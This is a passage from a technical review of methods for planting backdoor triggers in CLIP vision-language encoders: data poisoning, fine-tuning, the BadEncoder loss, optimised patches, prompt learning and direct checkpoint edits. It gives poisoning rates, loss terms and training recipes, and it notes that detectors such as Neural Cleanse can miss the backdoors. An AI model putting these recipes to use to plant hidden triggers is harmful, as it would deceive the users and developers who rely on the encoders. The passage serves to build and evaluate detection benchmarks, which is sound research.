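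### Why the two encoders differ

The transformer learned the blended image and the periodic signal better than ResNet-50 did, but it learned the filter, the warp and the optimised trigger less well. Huang and colleagues report these figures without explaining the pattern, so the explanation below is conjecture.

One candidate is the first step of the transformer. ViT-B/16 cuts a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 squares and multiplies each square by the same matrix $E$. For a blended trigger of strength $\alpha$, this gives

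$$E\big((1-\alpha)x+\alpha\Delta\big)=(1-\alpha)Ex+\alpha E\Delta$$

The last term is the same for every photograph, so the transformer can detect it by adding up small, consistent shifts over 196 squares. A warp produces no such constant term. Moving a pixel slightly makes it brighter or darker depending on what lies next to it, so the changes tend to cancel out across photographs. To detect a warp, the encoder has to pick up subtler signs, such as slightly broken edges. A ResNet may suit that task better because it slides small filters over overlapping parts of the image. A colour filter falls in between, since it shifts the average colour consistently but ordinary photographs also vary a lot in colour.

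The optimised trigger also fits this account if its pattern changes with the image, but the 13.2% is weak evidence. That transformer classified only 6.4% of clean images correctly, compared with 15% to 16% for the other transformers, so something else went wrong in the training run.

There is also a more general reason for caution. The paper estimates 1,800 GPU-hours for nine attacks on two encoders at about 100 hours per attack, which leaves room for only one run each. The same ResNet-50 also gave very different results on other data:

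| Trigger, ResNet-50 | CC3M | CC12M | RedCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.9% |
| Blended image | 75.9% | 96.0% | 98.3% |
| Periodic signal | 67.3% | 61.7% | 97.9% |
| Colour filter | 78.7% | 99.3% | 85.4% |
| Warping | 83.8% | 92.3% | 35.8% |
| Patch with unchanged captions | 95.0% | 91.5% | 94.9% |

The success of warping varies by 56 points even with the architecture held fixed. The 72-point gap between the two architectures is larger, but much of it could still come from the dataset or from chance. Training several models of each kind, and adding a transformer whose first layers are convolutions, would test the conjecture about the first step. For now, the reliable finding is that both versions of the patch work on ResNet-50 whatever the data, while the other triggers need checking each time.

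### Longer training, later training and several triggers at once

*CleanCLIP* reported a much higher ASR for two of the weaker triggers, 99.45% with a blend and 99.17% with a warp, both on ResNet-50 and at half the poisoning rate of Huang and colleagues. The triggers are not identical, since its blend mixes 80% of the photograph with 20% random noise. The training differs even more, because *CleanCLIP* used batches of 128 and more epochs, which took about 1.5 million steps, compared with about 67,000 for Huang and colleagues. Figures such as 75.9% and 83.8% are therefore not the upper limit for these triggers.

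A high ASR after pretraining is a poor predictor of how long the association lasts. *CleanCLIP* trained its planted models further on 10,000 clean pairs with a loss designed to remove backdoors. ASR fell from above 99% for all three triggers to 0.16% for the warp, 5.9% for the blend and 53.0% for the patch. The paper concludes that visible patches are harder to remove than triggers spread over the whole image. Ordinary fine-tuning with the CLIP loss on 100,000 clean pairs left all three at 98% or higher, so some further training of that kind is unlikely to remove the artifact.

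Having several artifacts in one encoder is useful for testing feature-finding methods. Huang and colleagues planted the patch, the filter and the warp together, either all pointing to one target or each to its own. With separate targets, the ASR was 74.7% on ResNet-50 and 36.2% on the transformer. On CC12M the same set-up reached 98.9%, but clean accuracy was only 14.7%, too low for the encoder to be a fair substitute for an ordinary one. Most models with a single trigger on that dataset had 25% or more.

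### Captions that stay as they were

In a caption-preserving pair, the image gets the trigger, and the caption, which already names the target concept, stays the same. To plant a patch for "banana" this way, a researcher searches for captions that contain the word and adds the patch to their images, so each caption still describes its image accurately. Caption-preserving pairs are the closest planted equivalent of a natural shortcut, such as a watermark that happens to appear mostly on one kind of photograph.

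They are also harder to make in quantity, because the dataset must already contain enough captions about the concept. *ToxicTextCLIP* searched 1 million pairs for captions about each ImageNet class and found fewer than 30 for over half of the classes. The 0.07% rate in the table requires 700 such captions per million pairs, so it is only possible for concepts that appear in captions as often as "banana".

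The association takes many more pairs to learn. *CleanCLIP* compared the two kinds on the same data with nearly the same patch:

| Pairs | Planted pairs in 3 million | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Caption-swapped | 75 | 95.26% |
| Caption-swapped | 300 | 98.1% |
| Caption-swapped | 1,500 | 99.94% |
| Caption-preserving | 1,500 | 83.58% |

Seventy-five caption-swapped pairs thus had more effect than 1,500 caption-preserving ones. The 75 pairs also worked far better in *CleanCLIP* than in the experiments of Carlini and Terzis, possibly because *CleanCLIP* used template captions and trained for many more steps. Huang and colleagues also found unchanged captions less effective, needing seven times the poisoning rate to reach 95.0% with them.

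### Why a visible object gets in the way

When a patched picture of a harbour has a caption about bananas, the patch is the only part of the image that the encoder can use to predict the caption. If the picture shows a banana, the encoder can use either the banana or the patch, and it may already have learned to associate bananas with such captions.

A small calculation makes the difference concrete. Take a batch of 1,024 pairs and suppose that the 1,023 wrong captions all have a similarity of zero. If $z$ is the similarity of the right caption divided by the temperature, that caption's share is

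$$p=\frac{e^{z}}{e^{z}+1023}$$

Suppose the encoder already recognises bananas and the banana contributes 8.3 to $z$. Then $p$ is 0.80, and the pull on the pair, which is proportional to $1-p$, is a fifth as strong as for a pair that does not match at all. To raise $p$ to 0.99, $z$ must grow to 11.5. The patch needs to contribute only 3.2 of this on the banana picture, but all 11.5 on the harbour picture.

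Suppose the patch is added to a new photograph of a harbour, whose content contributes 8.3 towards the description "harbour". If the patch contributes 3.2 towards "banana", "harbour" still scores higher, but if it contributes 11.5, "banana" does. The encoder responds to the patch in both cases, but the ASR is zero in the first, so someone who relies on the ASR alone would wrongly conclude that nothing had been planted.

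The example assumes that the contributions add up and that the encoder learned about bananas before it learned about the patch. *CleanCLIP* gives some evidence for this starting point. It used OpenAI's released CLIP to find the pairs whose image and caption matched least, which included about 970 of the 1,500 caption-swapped pairs with a patch and 3 of the 1,500 caption-preserving ones. An encoder that has learned what bananas look like already matches the caption-preserving pairs well, so learning the patch would improve the match very little.

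The patch probably reached 95% on ResNet-50 because it is a more dependable clue to the caption than the object is. These encoders miss many objects, and a caption with the word "banana" may belong to a picture of a cake, whereas the patch never changes. When 0.07% of pairs are patched, a batch of 1,024 contains 0.7 of them on average, so the patch alone usually identifies the right caption.

If this is right, unchanged captions should work less well in encoders that recognise objects better. The results on larger datasets are inconclusive. Clean accuracy rose to 27.7% on CC12M and 30.4% on RedCaps while the ASR stayed above 90%, but the number of planted pairs grew with the datasets, which would have raised the ASR.

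The visible object does not explain the transformer's 19.0% either. The transformer's clean accuracy was slightly lower than ResNet-50's, which should have made it easier for the patch to change its predictions. A simpler guess is that the transformer again needs up to ten times as many patched pairs as ResNet-50, or about 16,000, which may be more than the number of captions about bananas in the dataset.

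In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) provide indirect evidence on how an artifact competes with visible content. They overlaid handwritten digits on photographs and appended the same digits to the captions, which remained true. When each photograph had its own number, a small model trained from scratch matched images to captions perfectly with the digits and scored zero without them. Fine-tuned CLIP also relied fully on the digits, and without them it did worse than before fine-tuning. Both models learned the artifact even though the content of the photographs was still visible, so visible content alone does not prevent this.

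The effect of the digits depended on how much they helped to tell pairs apart. Bleeker and colleagues varied this by drawing the numbers from a smaller or larger range. The larger the range, the worse the models did once the digits were removed. CLIP was unaffected when every pair had the same number, because a mark that all images share cannot help to pick the right caption. Digits on the images alone also had no effect. A unique number is more informative than a banana patch, which only repeats information available from the banana itself. This fits the idea that an artifact has to add something the visible object does not supply.

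### How well the artifact predicts the caption

In all the patch experiments so far, every training image with the patch has a caption about the target concept. Natural watermarks are rarely so consistent. An invented dataset of 1 million image-text pairs, 2,000 of which have captions about buses, illustrates the difference. In one version, a watermark appears on 600 of the bus photographs and on 400 photographs of other things. In a second, a researcher adds a patch to 1,000 of the bus photographs and leaves their captions unchanged. In a third, the researcher adds 100 patched photographs of other things, with captions about buses.

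| | Natural watermark | Caption-preserving patch | Caption-swapped patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact, bus caption (a) | 600 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Artifact, other caption (b) | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| No artifact, bus caption (c) | 1,400 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| No artifact, other caption (d) | 997,600 | 998,000 | 998,000 |
| Images with the artifact that have a bus caption | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Bus captions whose image has the artifact | 30% | 50% | 4.8% |
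| Cramér's V | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.22 |

Cramér's V is a common measure of association. It is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when each predicts the other perfectly. For a table of two rows and two columns it is

$$V=\frac{|ad-bc|}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

The caption-swapped patch has the lowest V of the three, although its poisoning rate of 0.01% is the one that produced working backdoors in practice. Its V is low because most bus pictures lack the patch, but the encoder can still learn to associate the patch with the target caption. Among images with the artifact, the share that have the target caption is a better guide to how strongly the encoder responds.

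The 400 watermarked pictures of other things limit how strongly the encoder should respond to the watermark. Across all the pictures, the odds of a bus caption are 2,000 to 998,000, or 1 to 499. Among watermarked pictures they are 600 to 400, or 1.5 to 1, so the watermark multiplies the odds by about 750. A stronger response would reduce the loss on the 600 bus pictures but increase it by more on the other 400. The patch has no such counterexamples, so the loss keeps falling as the response grows, until training ends or the limited range of the similarity stops it. This is one reason to expect planted patches to be stronger than natural shortcuts.

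A second disadvantage of the natural watermark is that the bus is visible in most of the 600 pictures, so the watermark helps the encoder mainly where the bus is small, hidden or hard to recognise. On a new picture, the watermark may shift the encoder's output modestly towards "bus" but seldom change the predicted class.

### Weaker correlations and natural objects

In *RaVL*, Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024) built their test models around such imperfect associations, though they fine-tuned pretrained models rather than pretraining their own. They used Cramér's V to choose training data in which an image feature and a word closely coincide. The feature was a red rectangle in pictures of digits and clothing, and one of the objects already in the photographs in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. They illustrate this kind of correlation with a dataset in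 which butterflies nearly always appear with flowers.

Varma and colleagues then checked whether each model had learned the association, using data where the correlation is absent. The model had to do worse on pictures of the target class when the feature was missing, and worse on pictures of some other class when the feature was present. They kept a model only if both differences exceeded 10 percentage points in all three training runs on the same data.

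Many attempts failed this check. There were 100 datasets with the red rectangle and 520 with natural objects. For CLIP with a ResNet-50, 129 rectangle models and 171 natural-object models passed. At three runs per dataset, that comes to 43 of the 100 datasets and 57 of the 520. So the encoder does not always learn a correlation in the data, and natural objects took hold far less often than the rectangle. The two groups also differ in the kind of picture and perhaps in the strength of the correlation, so the lower rate for natural objects may not be due to their being natural.

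The detection methods did better on models that had learned stronger associations. Across several pretrained models, 654 models passed at the threshold of 10 points and 168 at 40 points. An earlier method, Spurious-Aware Detection, scored 20.0 on the larger group, where random ranking scored 21.2, and 42.0 on the 168 strongest, where random ranking scored 12.5. The method introduced in *RaVL* rose from 61.8 to 91.1. A benchmark with only perfectly predictive patches could therefore make a method look useful even if it does no better than random ranking on weaker associations.

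*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) uses a concept already in the pictures, such as water, as the trigger. It scores every training image for that concept and ranks the images by score, so no one has to add an artificial-looking pattern such as a pasted square. But CLIP also legitimately uses water to recognize beaches and boats, so a method that reports water has not necessarily found the planted association. The answer key would have to specify the wrong target as well as the concept.

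### Planting through the captions

*ToxicTextCLIP* changes only the wording of the captions, which is part of the second design choice. Its premise is that a caption about the target usually also mentions other things, such as the surroundings, that may have little to do with the target. It selects captions whose incidental content suits the target concept and uses a text generator to produce more of them.

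*ToxicTextCLIP* gave each of 24 photographs 35 captions about a randomly chosen class and trained on 1 million pairs from CC3M. The attack succeeded for 15 photographs (62.5%) with existing captions about the class, and for 23 (95.83%) with captions selected and generated by the paper's method. On YFCC, the counts were 16 and 22. Leaving out either selection or generation gave results in between. These results support the suspicion that the web captions Carlini and Terzis used made their patch less effective, though *ToxicTextCLIP* did not test patches.

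The researchers also put triggers into the text. They added a nonsense word or a fixed sentence to captions about various things and paired these captions with pictures of boats, so that a search query containing the trigger would return a boat picture first. On CC3M, the fixed sentence worked for 98.68% of queries, compared with 64.41% when the sentence was in randomly chosen captions and 0.38% without planting. The nonsense word reached 92.66%.

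These text triggers are unsuitable for testing a method that searches an image encoder. The boat pictures carry no artifact, so training can create the association by moving the trigger's text embedding towards those of boat pictures, without changing the image encoder. If that happens, a search of the image encoder would be correct to find nothing.

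## Fine-tuning a released model on patched or watermarked images

Most of the encoders in the pretraining experiments classify fewer than a third of ImageNet photographs correctly, because training a good CLIP model from scratch takes more data and computing time than most researchers have. Fine-tuning avoids this problem by continuing the training of a released model on a small dataset that contains the planted association, so the result keeps most of the original model's abilities. Singh and colleagues tried both methods with a trigger blended into the whole image. Training from scratch on 1 million pairs gave an ASR of 91.3%, but the model classified only 5.9% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. Fine-tuning OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP model gave an ASR of 99.4% and a clean accuracy of 57.7%.

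### What training can reuse

A released CLIP model already recognises bananas, so fine-tuning it to associate a trigger with bananas does not have to teach it to recognise them. The model may not have to learn to detect the trigger either, since many watermarks consist of written words, and Dreyer and colleagues found that CLIP models have components tied to written words. Fine-tuning could therefore plant a watermark by changing how an existing lettering feature affects the embedding.

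A simplified last layer shows how this would work. Suppose that the layer adds up features (leaving out the final scaling of the embedding to a fixed length):

$$f(x)=\sum_i h_i(x)\,w_i$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is how strongly feature $i$ responds to image $x$, and $w_i$ is the direction in which the feature pushes the embedding. For a loss $\ell$,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_i}=h_i(x)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f(x)}$$

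so each training step changes $w_i$ in proportion to the feature's response. If a lettering feature responds strongly to the watermark, its direction starts to turn towards "banana" at the first step. If the trigger changes none of the $h_i$, no adjustment of the last layer can separate triggered images from clean ones, and training has to build a new feature in the earlier layers.

Redirecting the lettering feature would also move a photograph of a street sign towards "banana", because the direction $w_i$ applies to every image with lettering. Ordinary pairs with lettering in the training data counteract this, so fine-tuning may produce a narrower feature instead. The difference matters for testing a feature-finding method, because a redirected feature would respond to all kinds of lettering, while a new one would respond only to the planted watermark.

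A researcher could check which of the two happened by overlaying other words, such as "Sample" or "Copyright", and measuring how much more often the modified model predicts "banana" than the original does. Neither Singh and colleagues nor *BadEncoder* reports such a check or follows individual features through training, so the idea that fine-tuning redirects old features is a hypothesis.

Another reason fine-tuning might plant an artifact quickly is that a pair's gradient shrinks as the encoder learns to match it. Suppose 0.5% of the pairs in batches of 256 carry the trigger. At the start of pretraining, all pairs have gradients of about the same strength, so the planted pairs contribute about 0.5% of the total. If a released model already assigns a probability of 0.8 (an invented figure) to the correct caption of each clean pair, the gradient strength is 0.2 for those pairs but still near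 1 for the planted ones. The planted pairs then contribute about 2.4% of the total. This is only a rough guide because the directions of the gradients also matter.

### Changing only the data

Singh and colleagues kept the ordinary contrastive loss and changed only the training pairs. They took 400,000 pairs from CC3M, added a trigger to 2,000 of the images and replaced those images' captions with sentences about bananas, built from the 80 templates commonly used for zero-shot classification. They then trained OpenAI's released models on these pairs for five epochs with a peak learning rate of 0.00001, a hundredth of the rate Huang and colleagues used for pretraining. Each model trained on the trigger 10,000 times over about 7,800 steps, compared with about 87,900 steps in the pretraining runs of Carlini and Terzis.

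Some of their triggers are random noise, as in earlier work. The others have a visible structure:

- coloured stripes one pixel wide, either in a patch of 16 × 16 pixels or over the whole image at 3% strength
- low-contrast triangles over the whole image at 15% strength, which imitate a type of watermark
- the red word "Watermarked" at 50% strength

| Trigger | Clean accuracy, ResNet-50 | ASR, ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy, ViT-B/32 | ASR, ViT-B/32 |
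|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 57.5% | 99.2% | 59.6% | 89.9% |
| Striped patch | 57.6% | 99.8% | 59.8% | 99.1% |
| Noise over the whole image | 57.7% | 99.4% | 58.6% | 50.9% |
| Stripes over the whole image | 57.6% | 95.6% | 59.7% | 99.8% |
| Triangles | 57.4% | 85.7% | 58.9% | 99.7% |
| "Watermarked" | 56.9% | 95.6% | 59.3% | 99.8% |

A warp trigger, planted only in the ResNet-50, reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.2%. The method also worked for other target concepts. With the striped patch as the trigger, the ASR was 99.2% for both "refrigerator" and "strawberry".

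The results for the transformer fit the idea that training reuses old features. Lettering and triangles came close to 100%, while noise, which CLIP is less likely to have a feature for, reached only 50.9%. But the order was reversed for the ResNet-50, where noise reached 99.4% and triangles 85.7%. The triggers also differ in strength, so we can't tell from these results whether training reuses old features. A fairer comparison would overlay real words and scrambled letter shapes at the same size, colour and transparency.

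The unmodified ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 59.6%, so fine-tuning lowered accuracy by two to three points. On COCO, which tests whether a correct caption is among the five closest to an image, the score rose slightly, from 72.8% to between 73.1% and 73.3% for the six triggers in the table. Further training on web captions, rather than the planting itself, could explain both changes. To isolate the effect of planting, a researcher can fine-tune a second copy on the same 400,000 pairs with their original images and captions. That copy is also the right baseline for a feature-finding method, because any feature that appears in both copies comes from the fine-tuning data in general.

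### How few pairs are enough

At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, the striped patch still had an attack success rate of 92% on the ResNet-50. This rate amounts to 200 planted pairs and a total of 1,000 presentations during fine-tuning. Carlini and Terzis trained from scratch and got about 50% with 300 pairs and 9,000 presentations.

The two experiments differ in more than their starting point. Singh and colleagues also used template captions and the AdamW optimiser, both of which may raise the ASR in pretraining too. Still, their model could already tell a banana from 999 other classes far better than a model trained on 3 million pairs, and this alone should make it easier to associate a patch with the word "banana".

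The largest model, a ViT-L/14 with images of 336 × 336 pixels, was trained for eight epochs at double the rate, 1%, because five epochs did not bring both triggers above 95%. The striped patch then reached 100% and the watermark 99.3%, with a clean accuracy of about 73.5%. Both triggers also exceeded 99%, with a clean accuracy of about 75%, in SigLIP, a relative of CLIP trained with a different loss. A watermark can therefore be planted in encoders as good as those people use.

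The ViT-L/14 results also show that a trigger with an ASR of 100% on class names can still fail on captions. Singh and colleagues repeated the test with captions instead of class names and counted how often a caption about the target was among the five closest to a triggered image. The watermark succeeded 97.7% of the time, and the striped patch only 22.6%. Plausibly, a patched photograph of a harbour lies closer to "banana" than to any other class name, but detailed captions about harbours lie closer still. The patch would then have shifted the embedding without removing the information about the rest of the image.

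For the ResNet-50 with the watermark, they plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, and clean and triggered images form two separate clusters. They show no such plot for the untouched model. CLIP already responds to lettering, so some of the separation may have existed before fine-tuning.

All of these pairs have swapped captions, so the recipe doesn't show how well a released model learns a watermark from photographs that keep their correct captions. Caption-preserving pairs were less effective in pretraining, and the gap may be wider in fine-tuning because released CLIP recognises the visible objects better.

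### Checking which encoder changed

With template captions, an association between a patch and "banana" could lie partly in the text encoder, where a search of the image encoder would miss it. One can test this directly by measuring the ASR of the modified image encoder with the original text encoder, and then of the original image encoder with the modified text encoder.

In *Beyond Native Success*, Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned ViT-B/32 models from OpenAI's weights. Their dataset had ten classes, so an untouched model assigns about 10% of triggered images to the target class. When they planted the trigger with poisoned image-text pairs, the attack success rate was 99.99% for the modified image encoder with the original text encoder, and 9.94% for the original image encoder with the modified text encoder. In this case, nearly all of the association between trigger and target was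 in the image encoder.

This result answers, at least for fine-tuning, a question that the pretraining experiments left open. It does not cover every caption set or trigger, but a researcher can repeat the encoder swap for each new plant using only the two checkpoints and no training. Freezing the text encoder during fine-tuning would guarantee the same result.

Singh and colleagues write that a backdoor of this kind would not carry over easily to LLaVA and similar systems, because these use CLIP's image encoder without its text encoder, but they report no experiment on this. The swap makes their explanation less convincing, since it shows that the association does not depend on a modified text encoder. Their conclusion may still be right, because the language model receives the image encoder's output through a separately trained connection, which could weaken or remove the trigger's effect.

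### A loss written for the purpose

*BadEncoder* fine-tunes a copy of the released image encoder using unlabelled images and at least one reference photograph of the target, such as a truck, but no captions. It trains the copy to give any image with the trigger the same embedding as the reference photograph. It does not change the text encoder.

Write $f$ for the original image encoder, $f'$ for the copy, $r$ for the reference photograph, $p$ for the trigger, $D$ for the set of unlabelled images and $s$ for cosine similarity. For a single target and reference, the loss has three terms:

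$$L_0=-\underset{x\in D}{\mathrm{mean}}\;s\big(f'(x\oplus p),f'(r)\big)$$

$$L_1=-s\big(f'(r),f(r)\big)$$

$$L_2=-\underset{x\in D}{\mathrm{mean}}\;s\big(f'(x),f(x)\big)$$

Training minimises $L_0+\lambda_1L_1+\lambda_2L_2$, with $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ both set to 1 by default. $L_0$ moves the embeddings of triggered images towards that of the reference photograph. $L_1$ keeps the reference photograph's embedding where the original encoder put it, and $L_2$ does the same for clean images. When training starts, the copy equals the original, so $L_1$ and $L_2$ are already at their minimum of −1 and only $L_0$ can fall.

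An experiment with a small ResNet-18 shows that the terms depend on one another. The readout, a classifier for ten kinds of object trained on the embeddings, was 76.14% accurate with the unmodified encoder.

| Terms in the loss | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| Without $L_0$ | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| Without $L_1$ | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| Without $L_2$ | 50.08% | 9.09% |

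Only $L_0$ connects the trigger to the truck. If $L_2$ is removed, accuracy collapses, and the ASR falls with it because the classifier no longer classifies the reference photograph as a truck. $L_2$ also prevents the encoder from minimising $L_0$ by giving every image the same embedding.

The ASR depended heavily on the choice of reference photograph. It was 99.73% with one photograph of a truck, 11.64% with a second and 0.23% with a third. The classifier had misclassified the second and the third. Even with the untouched encoder, the classifier answered "truck" for 10.38% of triggered images, so with the third photograph the trigger had evidently moved nearly all triggered images, but to the wrong class. Someone who looked only at the ASR would have discarded this encoder as a failed plant, although a method that searches for features should find the trigger in it. Using all three photographs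 together raised the ASR to 99.24%.

*BadEncoder* ties the trigger to particular photographs and only indirectly to a concept. If the truck in a reference photograph stands on grass under a blue sky, the planted embedding also encodes the grass and the sky. An answer key for such a model should name the photographs as well as the word "truck".

For OpenAI's CLIP, the trigger was a white square of 50 × 50 pixels, which covers about 5% of the image, and the unlabelled data were 50,000 small photographs of objects and animals. Training took 200 epochs in batches of 16, with a learning rate of 0.000001. That is 625,000 steps and 10 million presentations of triggered images, a thousand times as many as Singh and colleagues used. The published recipe therefore needs little data but a lot of training. A shorter schedule may well suffice, but the CLIP experiments do not include one.

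The purpose-built loss has a practical advantage if a test needs several artifacts. On the small ResNet-18, white, green and purple squares in different places each triggered their own target at least 99.73% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by about half a point. When Huang and colleagues planted three triggers with separate targets by pretraining on CC3M, the attack success rate was much lower.

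### Classifiers trained on the embeddings

The trigger planted in CLIP also controls classifiers that other people train on CLIP's image embeddings. *BadEncoder* trained networks with two hidden layers on clean labelled images and tested them on images with the white square. The attack success rate (ASR) was 99.33% for traffic signs, 99.81% for objects and 99.99% for house-number digits, compared with 5.37%, 10.00% and 20.79% for the untouched encoder.

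Carlini and Terzis had found that their patch left a linear probe largely unaffected, and the difference between the two losses may explain why. $L_0$ moves triggered images to the embedding of a real truck photograph, so any classifier that recognises that photograph will call them trucks. The contrastive loss only requires that a triggered image be closer to captions about the target than to other captions. An embedding can satisfy this without lying among photographs of the target, so a probe fitted to photographs may be unaffected by the patch.

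The results of Xiang and colleagues make this explanation less certain. In their models, an association planted by poisoned image-text pairs also controlled classifiers trained on the frozen image embeddings, with an average ASR of 99.98% over three runs. Their task had ten classes instead of a thousand, and they started from a trained model when planting the association. Either difference could matter. But another of their results for this readout is hard to reconcile with how the readout is supposed to work, as explained below under prompt learning, so an independent repetition would be useful.

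Minimizing $L_0$ also pushes the model toward a more extreme effect than most natural shortcuts are likely to produce, because $L_0$ is lowest when all triggered images have exactly the same embedding, whatever else they show. In *BackdoorIDS*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) give evidence that planted triggers can dominate an embedding. They covered more and more small squares of an image and tracked its embedding. A clean image's embedding changed gradually, while a triggered image's embedding hardly moved until enough of the trigger was covered, and then jumped. They interpret this as the trigger taking nearly all of the encoder's attention. A watermark that only makes an image somewhat more banana-like should not cause such a jump, so a feature-finding method may detect a dominant planted trigger more easily than a weak natural association.

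Some detection methods can miss even an artifact that is easy to find. *BadEncoder* tested Neural Cleanse, which searches a classifier for a pattern that sends all images to one class, on three classifiers built on ResNet-18 encoders that the study had modified to respond to triggers. The anomaly scores were between 1.25 and 1.94, below the method's threshold of 2 for reporting a backdoor, so it missed all three.

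### Triggers optimised against the original model

In the methods described so far, the researcher chooses a fixed trigger before training. Other methods compute the trigger from the model they are about to modify. One is BadCLIP, published by Siyuan Liang and colleagues in 2024. According to Singh and colleagues, it compares clean images with the target text to select borderline cases, uses these to optimise a 16 × 16 pixel patch, and then poisons the model while trying to keep its weights close to the originals. The paper's full title describes the method as "dual-embedding guided", and Xiang and colleagues say this guidance aligns the visual pattern with the meaning of the target text.

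Singh and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 98.8% and a clean accuracy of 58.6% for the CLIP ResNet-50 that Liang and colleagues released. Xiang and colleagues planted the association in a ViT-B/32 and found, by swapping encoders, that the modified image encoder alone carried it, with an ASR of 99.93%. The method therefore changes the image encoder, which is the one a feature search would examine.

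What makes it awkward for a test is the optimised patch. Optimisation looks for pixels that move many different images towards "banana" in the original model. If it succeeds, the patch works to some extent before anyone has planted anything. The part of the effect that comes from planting is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(f',p)-\mathrm{ASR}(f,p)$$

where $f$ is the original encoder and $f'$ the modified one. Suppose that an optimised patch already sends 40% of images to "banana" in untouched CLIP and 98% after fine-tuning. Planting then added 58 points, and the other 40 come from a sensitivity that OpenAI's training had left in the model. Singh and colleagues do not report the first of these two figures for the patches they tested.

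Subtracting the baseline corrects the ASR, but it does not settle which answers from a feature-finding method should count as correct. The optimised patch may have acquired the yellow of a banana or a texture that CLIP associates with fruit. A method that returns "yellow curved shapes" would then be describing something true about the original model, and it is unclear whether this counts as finding the planted artifact. A patch optimised towards the concept may not even count as an artifact any more.

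The size of the baseline depends on the search. Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out in *CLIP-Inspector* that methods for reconstructing a trigger sometimes converge on universal adversarial noise, a pattern that fools the model on nearly any image although nobody planted it. Their own search allows each pixel to change by at most 4 out of 255 brightness levels and takes 32 steps. It typically finds no effective pattern for classes without a backdoor, and it correctly sorted 47 of 50 models into clean and backdoored. But a visible patch allows much larger changes to its pixels, and Singh and colleagues optimised one for the ViT-B/32 over about 2,000 steps (50 epochs of 5,000 images). A search that strong and long might find an effective pattern in a clean model even where the *CLIP-Inspector* search finds none.

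The same ViT-B/32 experiments suggest that a test model does not need an optimised trigger. The optimised patch reached an ASR of 95.0%, compared with 89.9% for a fixed patch of random noise and 99.1% for the fixed striped patch under the same training schedule. *BadEncoder* could also have optimised its trigger together with the encoder, but its plain white square worked well enough. A square that was not fitted to the model can still have a baseline above zero, but the researcher has no reason to expect it to resemble the target.

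A later paper, *BadCLIP++* (2026), reports that when 0.3% of the training data carry the planted association, the attack success rate is near-perfect across five architectures, with no loss of clean accuracy.

### Implants made by prompt learning

BadCLIP is also the name of a second method, which Jiawang Bai and colleagues published in the same year as Liang's (2024). It uses prompt learning, which adapts CLIP to a task by training part of the text input instead of the encoders. In the version that Jindal and colleagues study, a small network called a meta-net produces extra tokens from each image. The text encoder receives these tokens along with the class name, and training changes only the meta-net.

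An ordinary zero-shot classifier compares every image with the same set of text embeddings. Here the text embeddings differ from image to image. With $h(x)$ for the output of the meta-net and $c_i$ for the name of class $i$, the probability of class $i$ is

$$\tilde p(i\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(s(f(x),\,g(h(x),c_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\big(s(f(x),\,g(h(x),c_k))/\tau\big)}$$

where $g$ is the text encoder. The image $x$ occurs twice in each similarity, once through the image encoder and once through the meta-net. Bai's method optimises a faint perturbation of the whole image together with the meta-net until the perturbed images get the target class. It can succeed by moving the image embedding $f(x)$ or by moving the text embeddings, and since the image encoder stays frozen, most of the change happens on the text side. Jindal and colleagues found that the embeddings of clean and triggered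 images largely overlap, whereas the tokens from the meta-net collapse into a tight cluster for triggered images. They put the ASR of the method above 99%.

Xiang and colleagues tested the trained prompt and the trigger, together and separately, on their ten-class task. The ASR was 100% with both, 10.02% with the prompt alone, 9.98% with the trigger alone and 10.19% with neither. The last three rates are about what guessing would give, so the trigger by itself did not make the frozen model choose the target.

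This is why it is puzzling that they also report an ASR of 100% for Bai's method on classifiers trained on frozen image embeddings. A classifier that uses only image embeddings has no access to the prompt, and the trigger alone had no effect in the other experiment. The 100% equals the result of the method's own test, which they also describe as downstream classification, so the entry may come from a classifier that still used the prompt, in which case it is not evidence about the image encoder.

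A model of this kind would be a misleading test of methods that search image encoders. The attack success rate shows that the backdoor works, but the association is in the meta-net and the text embeddings it produces. A sparse autoencoder trained on the image embeddings might find no direction for the trigger, and the benchmark would count this as a miss even though the method had described the encoder correctly. Changing the trigger does not solve the problem, since Jindal and colleagues also planted blended images and warps through prompt learning, again with both encoders frozen.

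Such a model can still serve as a negative control. Its image encoder has the same weights as the released model's, so a method that examines only the image encoder should return the same features for both. If the method reports a planted artifact in only one of them, the difference comes from the method's own randomness or from information it was not supposed to have.

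## Editing a checkpoint directly

In fine-tuning, training determines which weights change, whereas in a direct edit the researcher decides what should happen when the artifact appears and builds that into the network. There are two kinds of edit. One adds a lookup component that checks each image for a stored pattern and substitutes a stored result if it finds one, leaving the trained weights unchanged. The other computes new values for some of the existing weights so that the network's own arithmetic turns the artifact into the target concept. Either could make CLIP label a patched photo of a harbour as a cat, but what a feature-finding method would have to find is very different in each case.

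### A lookup added to the network

Guo and colleagues' method, EDT (for "efficient, data-free, training-free"), adds a lookup. This works because a vision transformer's first layer embeds each square of the picture separately, so an opaque grey square gets the same embedding whatever the rest of the picture shows.

The lookup is a table, which they call a codebook. Each entry has three parts:

- a key, which is the embedding of the trigger square
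- a location, which is the number of the square where the trigger will sit
- a value, which is the embedding of a whole photograph of the target, such as a cat

Making an entry requires only running the trigger and the cat photograph through the first layer and storing the results. For each new image, the lookup computes the cosine similarity between the key and the embedding at the stored location. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the lookup replaces all of the image's embeddings with those of the cat photograph.

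Write $E(x)$ for the first layer's embeddings of all the squares of image $x$, $E_l(x)$ for the one at location $l$, and $F$ for the remaining layers, so that the original encoder is $f(x)=F(E(x))$. With key $k$, value $v$, threshold $\epsilon$ and cosine similarity $s$, the edited encoder is

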